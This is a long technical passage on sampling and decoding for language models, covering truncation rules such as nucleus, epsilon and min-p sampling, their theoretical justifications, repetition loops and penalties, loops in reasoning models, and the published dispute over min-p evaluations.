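Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far too predictable, partly because it often fell into repetitive loops. Plain sampling from GPT-2 produced text that was too unpredictable, with almost twice the perplexity of human text. Since plain sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution, that distribution must differ from that of human writing. Plain samples did match human word frequencies more closely than the output of any other method, and Eikema and Aziz had found a similar match for translation models. A model can therefore use rare words about as often as people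 do but put them in the wrong places.

Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in perplexity and had the highest HUSE score, 0.97, but its lead over top-k with k = 640, which scored 0.94, was small. The clearer result is that a small k, such as the 40 then in common use, made the text too predictable. Truncated text at first had a HUSE score of almost zero, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in when they generated the texts for this test, so the reported HUSE scores describe that mixture and not the sampling rules as people use them.

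Later comparisons found that truncation helps but differed on which rule is better. In an informal review of generated stories, *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) favoured nucleus sampling over top-k with k = 40. The nucleus stories were vivid but often wandered off topic, while the top-k stories ranged from coherent but dull to unintelligible.

Wiher and colleagues had people rate texts on an eight-point scale. For dialogue, the average was 3.3 for plain sampling, 3.9 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 and 4.2 for top-k with k = 30. For summaries, the averages were 1.8, 4.0 and 4.3. Truncating thus made a bigger difference than the choice between the two rules. Beam search scored higher than all three on both tasks, but the sampling methods did better in story writing.

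The benefit may also shrink as models improve. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) used MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, up to a maximum of 1. For GPT-2 Small, nucleus sampling scored 0.87, compared with an earlier result of 0.59 for plain sampling. For GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters, nucleus sampling scored 0.94 and plain sampling 0.88. The trend was uneven, since plain sampling scored lowest, at 0.37, with the second-smallest model.

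### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Holtzman and colleagues showed that cutting the tail improved the text, but not why the tail was unreliable. Hewitt and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty used in training. For each token in the training data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that cannot determine exactly which tokens are impossible does best to give all of them a little probability. This helps prediction but harms generated text, because a sampler will eventually draw the impossible tokens.

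They modelled this as a mixture:

P(x) = λ P\*(x) + (1 − λ) Q(x)

Here P\* is the true next-token distribution, Q is a nearly uniform one, and λ is close to 1. Adding a little of Q is called smoothing. With λ = 0.98, smoothing accounts for roughly the 2% of bad tokens in the earlier example. Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by keeping only the tokens that have nonzero probability under P\*.

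Older language models show the effect clearly, because engineers added the smoothing by hand. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four by counting what followed them in its training text. Hewitt and colleagues trained one on 10,000 documents. Without smoothing, it wrote text that made sense for a few words at a time. With uniform smoothing, it turned to gibberish as soon as it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The model had no counts for the resulting sequence, so the next word came from the smoothing as well.

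The theory also gives a reason to criticize nucleus sampling. If Q is nearly uniform, it spreads its share of the mixture over some 50,000 tokens. Even if that share were 20% and a token got one and a half times the average, a token that came only from Q would have a probability of about 0.000006. A token with a probability of 1% must therefore come at least partly from the true distribution. Yet nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 can cut tokens with probabilities of almost 5%. When a document starts with "Donald", for example, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling cuts every other continuation. To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues proposed epsilon and eta sampling, which cut tokens below a probability threshold.

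The account assumes that the model's distribution is such a mixture, that Q is nearly uniform, and that there is less smoothing when the true distribution has high entropy. Hewitt and colleagues called the last assumption "probably the most tenuous". They defended it by arguing that a model usually learns a wide range of continuations from many examples.

Other measurements support the general idea. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that models gave too little probability to well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed ones. The third assumption has less support. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, with the tokens that actually came next in that data. Among prefixes that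 appeared at least 10,000 times, predictions tended to be less accurate when the entropy was higher. For the largest model, the rank correlation between entropy and error was 0.81. The study did not measure smoothing directly, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models estimate high-entropy distributions best.

### When a threshold is safe

Top-k and nucleus sampling both keep the tokens above a probability threshold that changes at every step. Finlayson and colleagues proved how high this threshold must be to exclude every token whose true probability is zero. Their proof doesn't require Q to be uniform.

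The key assumption is that the model gives every token at least a fraction s of its true probability. (In the paper, s is written as exp(−δ), where δ is the largest underestimate in log probability.) Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the model wrongly adds to one token must come from the others. Each of the others can lose at most a fraction 1 − s of its true probability, and their true probabilities add up to at most one, so together they lose at most 1 − s. The model therefore can't overestimate any token by more than 1 − s, and a token with a true probability of zero gets at most that much. If a rule keeps only tokens to which the model gives a probability above 1 − s, all of them have a nonzero true probability.

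With s = 0.98, the safe threshold is 0.02. In the peaked example, this keeps "is" and "'s". In the flat example, it keeps nothing, because each of the 100 names has a probability of 0.0098. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to one token, so it is too cautious to explain why nucleus sampling works on flat distributions. There, nucleus sampling keeps many tokens far below the safe threshold. A threshold of 0.0009, one of the values used with GPT-2, would be safe only if the model never underestimated any token by more than 0.09%.

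"Nonzero true probability" is also a low standard, because Finlayson and colleagues define the true distribution as the one that internet text comes from, and that text includes spelling mistakes and spam. The theorem can rule out tokens that nobody would write, but it doesn't show that the remaining tokens are good.

### The softmax bottleneck

A threshold can't drop a bad token while keeping a less probable good one. Finlayson and colleagues tried to do both by using the softmax bottleneck, a source of error that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) had identified.

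A model computes each token's logit by combining a list of d numbers for the prefix with a fixed list of d numbers for that token. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Only the prefix's 1,600 numbers can vary, so the model can't set all 50,257 logits independently.

The paper gives an example with three tokens and d = 1. The tokens' fixed numbers are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model multiplies all three by a single number h. With h = 2.55, softmax gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Changing h changes all three probabilities at once, so the model can't produce most distributions over three tokens. The first token can never be the most probable, because its fixed number lies between the other two.

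The general statement uses a matrix in which each column holds the log-probabilities for one prefix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its columns, and the model's matrix has rank at most d + 1. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) explains that if the true matrix has a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong for some prefixes, however well it is trained.

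These errors follow a pattern that a decoding rule can use. If training has found the best possible h for a prefix, the weighted average of the tokens' fixed numbers is the same under the true distribution as under the model's. In the example, that average is about 0.585. Suppose also that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times what the model gives it. The rule then asks of each token whether its true probability could be zero:

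- **First token (0.33):** yes. True probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 would give the right average, so the rule drops it.
- **Second token (0.50):** no. Without it, the average could not exceed 0.55.
- **Third token (0.17):** no. Without it, the first token would need a true probability of about 0.78, and the limit is 0.63.

The rule keeps the third token and drops the first, even though the first is twice as probable. A threshold based on the 1.9 limit alone would keep only the second token.

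Finlayson and colleagues called the method basis-aware threshold sampling. When GPT-2 XL was choosing a token to follow "Taylor", the method dropped the fragment "Sw" but kept "Hanson", which was slightly less probable. The model probably gave "Sw" that much probability because its fixed numbers for "Sw" were similar to those for "Swift". The full calculation took over a minute, so they used an approximation that took about a second and didn't have to run for every token.

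At ordinary settings, no method was best for all four sizes of GPT-2. At strict settings, which are close to greedy decoding, the new method scored 2 to 3 points higher than eta sampling on a 100-point MAUVE scale for every size. Human judges preferred it 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another.

Researchers still dispute how much of the tail the bottleneck explains. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several papers as evidence that the bottleneck limits models in practice. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that in theory it doesn't affect greedy decoding, and that it also needs to be studied as a problem for training. Izzo isolated the effect of the limit by finding, for about 84,000 prefixes from the training data, the distributions that best matched the actual next tokens, restricted only by d = 2,560. These fitted far better than the predictions of any trained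 Pythia model, including the largest. At least for these prefixes, the models smoothed the data much more than the bottleneck required. But a Pythia model makes roughly 300 billion predictions in training, and a set larger than 84,000 prefixes might be harder to fit.

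## Repetition loops and texts that never end, 2019 to 2026

The repetitive loops of greedy decoding and beam search often run until the text reaches a length limit. Holtzman and colleagues counted how often GPT-2 Large ended a text with a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 73.7% of texts with greedy decoding, 28.9% with beam search, and 0.36% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Sampling can also produce loops, as top-k with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7 did in 8.9% of texts.

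### How a repeated phrase reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to a phrase each time it recurred. For most of the phrases they tried, including random strings of words, each repetition made the next one more probable.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback by giving a 750-million-parameter model sentences copied up to 100 times in a row and recording the probability of each token in each copy. The sentences came from Wikipedia, books and a random word generator. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the probabilities kept rising until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding writes probable sentences, which helps explain why it is so prone to loops.

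Xu and colleagues suggested that the model takes a shortcut by copying. Given "I love oranges. I love", it can predict "oranges" because that word followed "I love" the first time. Copying often works, because names and set phrases recur in long articles. But people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition made up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia data.

How long a loop lasts depends on the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the repeated sentence has ten tokens. If each has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence recurs with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the loop soon ends. At 0.99 per token, that probability rises to 0.90, and the loop runs for about nine more copies on average. At 0.999, it runs for about 100 more copies, or 1,000 tokens.

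### When truncation removes the way out

Truncation can keep a text from ever ending by removing the end-of-text token at every step. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that this can happen even with a model that, without truncation, ends its texts with probability one.

A toy model has two tokens, "ha" and the end-of-text token, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at every step. Under plain sampling, the probability that a text has not ended after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 0.00003 after 100 steps and approaches zero as n grows, so the text is certain to end eventually. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 keeps only "ha", because the probability of "ha" already exceeds 0.8. Top-k sampling with k = 1 also keeps only "ha". Under either rule, the output is always an endless "ha ha ha", a text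 that has a probability of zero under the model.

The theorem covers any rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at every step. For each such rule, there is a model whose texts end with probability one when sampled from its full distribution but never end under the rule. The proof constructs a network that always ranks the end-of-text token last while keeping its probability above a fixed positive number.

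Welleck and colleagues proposed always keeping the end-of-text token among the allowed tokens. In the example, this restores the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In general, the end-of-text token then has at least the probability that the model gave it, so the text must end, though it may repeat itself for a long time first.

Greedy decoding needs a different remedy, because adding the extra token would not change which token it selects. They built a model in which the probability of the end-of-text token rises at every step until it is the highest. They tested this on a small GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, the ordinary version ran past 500 tokens on 37.9% of prompts, and the new version never did. However, the new version was worse at predicting human text, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 20.9 for the ordinary version.

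The theorem doesn't establish how often real models fail to end a text. In experiments with older recurrent networks, nucleus sampling produced texts of 1,500 tokens or more at most 0.13% of the time, even with p = 0.2, an extremely strict setting.

Loops make the problem more likely because they push the probability of one token towards 1. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) showed that when p is above one half, nucleus sampling can choose only the loop's next token at a given step exactly when that token has a probability of at least p. A loop is "locked" if this is true at every step. They gave 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters prefixes that repeated a sentence or other short passage up to 200 times. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked during the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, compared with none under plain sampling.

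A possible exit from a loop makes little practical difference if it is too improbable. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, write lists, tables and other structured text at a temperature of 0.6. Without truncation, it looped until the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 attempts, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, still without truncation, it did so in 24.

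### Repetition penalties

The usual remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts more with each appearance. A multiplicative penalty divides positive logits by a number such as 1.2 and multiplies negative ones by it. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the effect of this penalty, although it would not change the softmax probabilities without the penalty.

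A presence penalty can be too weak to end a loop. Suppose the loop's next token has a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A presence penalty of 1.5 subtracts 1.5 from the token's logit, which divides the odds by e¹·⁵, or about 4.5. That leaves odds of 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.957, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 still keeps only that token. In ten of the 11 models that Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1.0 left at least 77% of the passages locked in a loop. A frequency penalty that counted over the whole text left none locked, because the penalty kept growing. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, the default in llama.cpp, at least 56% of the passages from the same ten models stayed locked.

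Stronger penalties damage the text more, because ordinary writing also reuses words. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a multiplicative penalty of 1.2 removed loops but made 73% of the outputs incoherent by the paper's measure. Qwen3's model card, as reproduced by the website AlphaNeural, suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 but warns that high values can make the model mix languages.

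A newer penalty called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", applies only to tokens that would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and it grows exponentially with the length of the copy. It leaves most ordinary reuse of words alone, but it can penalize mathematical derivations, which often repeat whole expressions. In Chen and Wang's tests, DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. When the user asked for exact repetition, DRY lowered the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

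DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of repeated tokens at every newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, so the penalty stays small in text that is full of them. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens of a repeated passage, 61% of the loops continued, compared with only 0.2% when they inserted one after every eight. They proposed a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. When this replaced DRY's length-based penalty, only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit, and accuracy in mathematics returned to its usual level. However, the new penalty produced fewer new list items than DRY on most models.

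Ending a loop does not guarantee that good text follows. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested outputs of 16,000 tokens at a temperature of 1. DRY cut the share of outputs with loops from 95–100% to 27–38% and made the text more varied, but quality ratings hardly changed.

### Unlikelihood training

Penalties change the decoding rule and leave the model as it was. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead. To the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, they added one for giving certain other tokens a high probability:

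loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the unwanted tokens c, and α sets the weight of the new penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. At first, the unwanted tokens were all those that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. In a second stage, the model generated its own continuations, and the training penalized tokens that belonged to repeated sequences.

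With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 28.3% after the first stage and to 5.8% after the second, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. For text generated with beam search, human judges preferred the new model's output to the original's 82% of the time.

The experiment bears on a disagreement about why loops occur. Holtzman and colleagues had suggested that the cause lies in how people use language. They reasoned that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most predictable text is never what a person would write, and better next-word prediction wouldn't fix this. Welleck and colleagues argued that the training objective was a main cause, because changing it greatly reduced repetition.

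But when Xu and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, each copy of a sentence still made the next more probable, and text from the two-stage version usually had little to do with the prompt. They instead trained a model on artificially repeated sentences, aiming to halve the probabilities at each copy. Each copy then made the next less probable, and perplexity fell from 25.7 to 24.3. This training stopped exact sentence loops, but 22% of the four-word sequences in the model's greedy text were still duplicates.

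### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive text units) appeared in it at least 20 times.

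All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that larger reasoning model's output, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped 76% of the time with greedy decoding and the 32-billion-parameter version 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest. Most of the other models also looped more on harder problems, with Phi-4-reasoning as the exception.

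A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore concluded that errors in learning were a key cause of looping. To isolate these errors, they trained small networks to find a path through a graph shaped like a wheel hub with five spokes. A starting point leads to the hub, and the goal is at the end of one spoke. The training examples are walks that, at each step, move towards the goal with probability 0.7 or return to the start with probability 0.3.

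Returning to the start and following a spoke outwards are easy to learn, but choosing the right spoke at the hub is hard. A model that can't tell which spoke is right does best in training by splitting the 0.7 equally, giving each spoke 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding goes from the start to the hub and back again, even though a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. The trained network behaved much like this. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, while picking a spoke at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. With shorter spokes, which made the choice easier to learn, it hardly looped.

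A second version of the task showed that loops can also come from small errors in the learned probabilities. The training walks chose all five spokes equally often and returned to the hub only after reaching a wrong end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities, but it tended to favour the same spokes each time it returned to the hub, so greedy decoding kept trying those spokes and succeeded only 44% of the time. When the training walks slightly favoured spokes they had not yet tried, greedy decoding succeeded every time.

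Repetition then makes further repetition more likely, so a loop becomes harder to leave. In the first version of the task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training examples with a walk that only looped. This was enough to push the model's probability of returning to the start towards 1 as a loop continued. A few repetitive documents in a real model's training data might have a similar effect.

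### Why a higher temperature helps

In the first graph task, the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to returning and 0.14 to each of the five spokes. At temperature T = 0.2, it leaves the hub along a spoke on 10% of its visits, compared with 52% at T = 0.5 and 70% at T = 1. The loop therefore ends sooner at higher temperatures, but the spokes remain equally likely at every temperature, so the model is no better at choosing the right one.

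Pipis and colleagues measured the drawbacks of relying on temperature in a variant of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong spokes. At a temperature of 1, the trained network took 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in 72% of attempts, while a perfect learner almost always would. The researchers called temperature a "stopgap" when the learning errors are large. In the task with only small errors, a temperature of 1 brought accuracy to about 99% with no extra length. Real reasoning models resembled the large-error case in one respect, since the OpenThinker students still wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even after looping had mostly disappeared.

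Later studies also found that raising the temperature reduces loops but doesn't eliminate them. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which had Qwen3-8B rate 200 stories, the loop rate fell from 14.5% with greedy decoding to 4.5% at a temperature of 1, but the model's ratings also agreed slightly less with the reference ratings. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops involving numbers persisted at a temperature of 1, and that most of the closed commercial models it tested had loop rates above 15% on such problems. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

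Developers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Qwen's documentation recommends 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and warns that greedy decoding can cause "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, especially in complex mathematics. Temperatures far above 1 produce incoherent text.

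These settings don't prevent every loop. At the recommended settings, the Qwen3-4B model in Chen and Wang's tests looped on none of the prose prompts but on 21% of the structured ones. Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in restricting the temperature setting, so developers can't always raise it when loops occur. According to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and later Gemini models will reject requests that include them.

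## Newer truncation rules and whether they help, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have proposed about a dozen more truncation rules. Like top-k and nucleus sampling, most of them keep the most probable tokens and differ only in where they put the cutoff. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that when two such rules cut the same sorted list, one rule's set of kept tokens always contains the other's. They found no exception in nearly a billion cutoffs logged from real runs.

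### Where each rule cuts

The table compares the rules on a vocabulary of seven tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. In the table, pᵢ and zᵢ are the probability and logit of token i, and p₁ and z₁ are those of the most probable token. H is the entropy, here 1.41 with natural logarithms, and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, here 1.27.

| Rule | Keeps token i if | Setting | Tokens kept | Retained mass |
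|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | pᵢ ≥ ε | ε = 0.09 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Eta | pᵢ ≥ min(ε, √ε · e⁻ᴴ) | ε = 0.09 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Min-p | pᵢ ≥ b · p₁ | b = 0.05 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Top-nσ | zᵢ ≥ z₁ − nσ | n = 1 | 3 | 0.85 |

Epsilon sampling uses the same threshold, ε, at every step. A real vocabulary needs a far smaller ε than the example's, such as 0.0009. Eta sampling lowers the threshold when the entropy is high. In the example, the threshold is √0.09 × e⁻¹·⁴¹ ≈ 0.073, so the token with probability 0.08 stays. Min-p sets the threshold to a fraction of the most probable token's probability, here 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. Top-nσ here keeps every token whose logit is within 1.27 of the highest, which means a probability of at least 0.14.

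Min-p and top-nσ both limit how far a token's logit can fall below the highest one. For min-p with b = 0.05, the limit is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the program applies temperature first, it divides the gaps between logits by T, so min-p allows an original gap of 3.0 × T. At T = 2, min-p keeps all seven tokens in the example. Top-nσ keeps the same three tokens at any temperature, because temperature divides both σ and the gaps by T.

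However, σ depends on every token in the vocabulary, including thousands of irrelevant ones, and Ding, Li and colleagues criticize top-nσ for this in *Min-k Sampling*. Their rule, Min-k, cuts where the sorted logits drop steeply, and temperature doesn't move that point either. Mirostat (2020) instead keeps adjusting its cutoff to hold the text's perplexity near a target. The p-less rule (2026) has no setting to tune and computes its cutoff from the collision entropy, which depends on how likely two independent draws are to give the same token.

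Locally typical sampling (2023) does not fit the nested pattern. It applies the idea of the typical set to single tokens by keeping those whose surprisal, −log pᵢ, is closest to the entropy, until their total probability reaches a quota τ. In the example, the entropy is 1.41 and the three most probable tokens have surprisals of 0.69, 1.61 and 1.90. With τ = 0.3, the rule keeps the second and third tokens and drops the first. Top-k with k = 1 keeps only the first, so the two sets have no tokens in common. When Khanbayov and Kurban applied the rule with τ = 0.2 to 2.8 million logged steps, it dropped the most probable token in 8.8% of them.

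### How far apart two rules are

Nesting makes it possible to run two rules on shared random draws, so that they write the same text for as long as possible:

1. Draw a token from whichever rule keeps more tokens at this step.
2. If the other rule also keeps that token, add it to both texts and go back to step 1.
3. If not, add it only to the first rule's text, and draw a replacement for the other text from the smaller set. The texts now differ, and each continues independently.

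Each text still follows exactly its own rule's distribution. At any step, the two rules choose the same token with probability equal to the smaller retained mass divided by the larger. For epsilon sampling and min-p in the example, that is 0.85/0.97, or 0.876. If every step had this probability, 93% of pairs would diverge within 20 tokens.

Rules at ordinary settings agree far more often than this, but their texts still diverge before long. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p with b = 0.05 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, using Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1. The two texts had diverged in 73% of cases by 256 tokens and in 93.5% by 1,024. Disagreement at about one token in 200 would produce the 73% figure.

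Different text seldom meant a different score. For eight pairs of settings, they calculated the probability of diverging within 256 tokens and measured the difference in accuracy over 1,000 pairs of texts. Five of the eight were:

| Settings compared | Probability of diverging | Accuracy difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.05, top-p 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 0.0 to 3.4 |
| Top-k 10, top-p 0.70 | 0.99 | −2.3 | −5.2 to 0.6 |
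| Top-k 10, top-k 320 | 0.54 | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Top-p 0.98, top-p 0.99 | 0.44 | −0.2 | −1.4 to 1.0 |
| Top-k 80, top-k 320 | 0.17 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

Many different derivations lead to the same answer. On one problem, the min-p and nucleus texts diverged at the ninth token, and both reached the correct answer, 160. Every text ran to the 256-token limit, often past its answer, so some of the divergence came too late to affect the answer. The figures come from one small model on problems with short answers, and they don't show whether readers would notice a difference between two stories.

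Differences this small take many samples to detect. Detecting a one-point gap between the min-p and top-p settings in the first row would take about 6,300 problems with one pair of texts each, and GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. With eight pairs per problem, about 790 problems would be enough. The 2025 AIME contest has only 30 problems, so it would take about 210 pairs per problem, and possibly no number would be enough. These estimates assume shared draws, which cut the variance to about a quarter of what separate runs on the same problems gave, because two identical texts contribute a difference of zero.

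### Decoding rules as solutions to optimization problems

Several theorists have described decoding rules as the best solutions to particular problems. The softmax with temperature T is the simplest case. Of all possible distributions q over the vocabulary, it is the one that maximizes

Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ + T · H(q)

The first term grows as high-scoring tokens get more of the probability, and the second grows as the probability spreads out. At T = 0 only the first term remains, which gives greedy decoding.

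Truncation keeps a set of tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Of all distributions q that use only those tokens, the result is the closest to the model's distribution p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). Its divergence is −log Z, where Z is the total probability that p assigns to the retained tokens. Top-k makes Z as large as possible for k tokens, so it gives the closest distribution to the model's that uses only k tokens. Nucleus sampling uses the fewest tokens that keep the divergence at or below the negative logarithm of its probability quota.

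Top-W (2026) considers how similar tokens are in the model's internal representation as well as how probable they are, so the tokens it keeps are not always the most probable ones.

A truncation rule that is optimal at each step can still distort the probabilities of whole texts. On the toy tree from the first section, dropping every token below 0.15 removes only B2. Rescaling then raises B1 from 0.36 to 0.40, while A1 stays at 0.21. The model's own probabilities haven't changed, so B1 gains on A1 only because the rule removed B2. In a long text, these rescaling factors multiply. Kempton and Burrell (2025), whose work Khanbayov and Kurban build on, call this local normalization distortion and found that it worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity. Even when the mathematics shows what a rule optimizes, it takes experiments to find out whether people prefer the resulting text.

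### The dispute over min-p

The best-known experiments of this kind concern min-p. Andrew Baker, an independent researcher, devised the rule and shared it with hobbyists who run open models. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) then presented it as a way to get better and more varied text, especially at high temperatures. The paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

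An example from the min-p paper shows the intended effect. When a sentence about rainbows breaks off at "dispersion of", the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers this to 34.4%. At that temperature, nucleus sampling still allows "water", "a" and "moisture", and draws "light" only 38% of the time. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and draws "light" 81% of the time.

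On GSM8K, using the open model Mistral 7B, min-p scored 35.2% and nucleus sampling 36.1% at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the scores were 30.9% and 27.7%, and at 1.5 they were 18.4% and 0.7%. Min-p's score fell less as the temperature rose, but greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than either rule at any of these temperatures.

They also had people rate the quality and diversity of stories by Llama 3 70B, a larger model from Meta, on a scale from 1 to 10. Fifty-four participants remained after attention checks. The study covered temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a strict and a loose setting for both min-p and top-p. The 2024 version of the paper concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

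Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings from the original min-p paper and disagreed with its conclusions. The original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone, and had pooled all the settings into a single statistical test. Its strict setting for nucleus sampling was p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Sets of three stories generated at that setting averaged only about 2 for diversity, which pulled down the overall average for nucleus sampling.

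At the loose settings, Schaeffer and colleagues tested min-p against each alternative on quality and diversity at all three temperatures, for 12 comparisons. Five were significant at the usual 5% level. After a correction for running 12 tests, the only significant difference was in quality between min-p and temperature alone at a temperature of 3. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, but mostly by margins that chance could explain. At a temperature of 1, for example, its average quality was 8.02, compared with 7.96 for temperature alone. Every participant also read the same three stories for each setting, so more participants would not have shown whether another three stories from the same rule would have scored as well.

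The second criticism was about tuning. A rule tested with more settings will tend to show a higher best score, even if it is no better. In a creative writing test judged by a language model, min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as nucleus sampling and ten times as many as temperature alone. The paper reported a win rate of 52.0% for min-p, although another min-p setting had scored 50.1%, and 50.1% for nucleus sampling, although another nucleus setting had scored 50.4%. Each figure had a margin of error of almost four points, so none of these differences meant much.

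To compare the rules fairly, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine open models on GSM8K, each in a base and a post-trained version. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings each for top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p. For each rule, they drew the same number of settings at random, up to 100, and compared the best scores. Schaeffer's 2025 blog post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

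This comparison measures how well each rule performs at its best temperature, so it can't show which rule is better for someone who has already chosen a high temperature. In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick a temperature first.

They also replied with a second human study, which used complete stories, less extreme settings for nucleus sampling and different software. The first study's software had truncated before applying temperature, which weakens the effect of truncation at high temperatures. The new software applied temperature first, and the differences became much larger:

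| Temperature | Temperature alone | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

These are average quality ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that min-p is rated much higher than the alternatives only where its own ratings are lower than at milder settings, so a user who wants the best stories gains nothing. However, the revised paper reports a diversity rating of 7.80 for min-p with b = 0.05 at a temperature of 2, which would be the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published data give 5.80, which would be lower than its rating at a temperature of 1.

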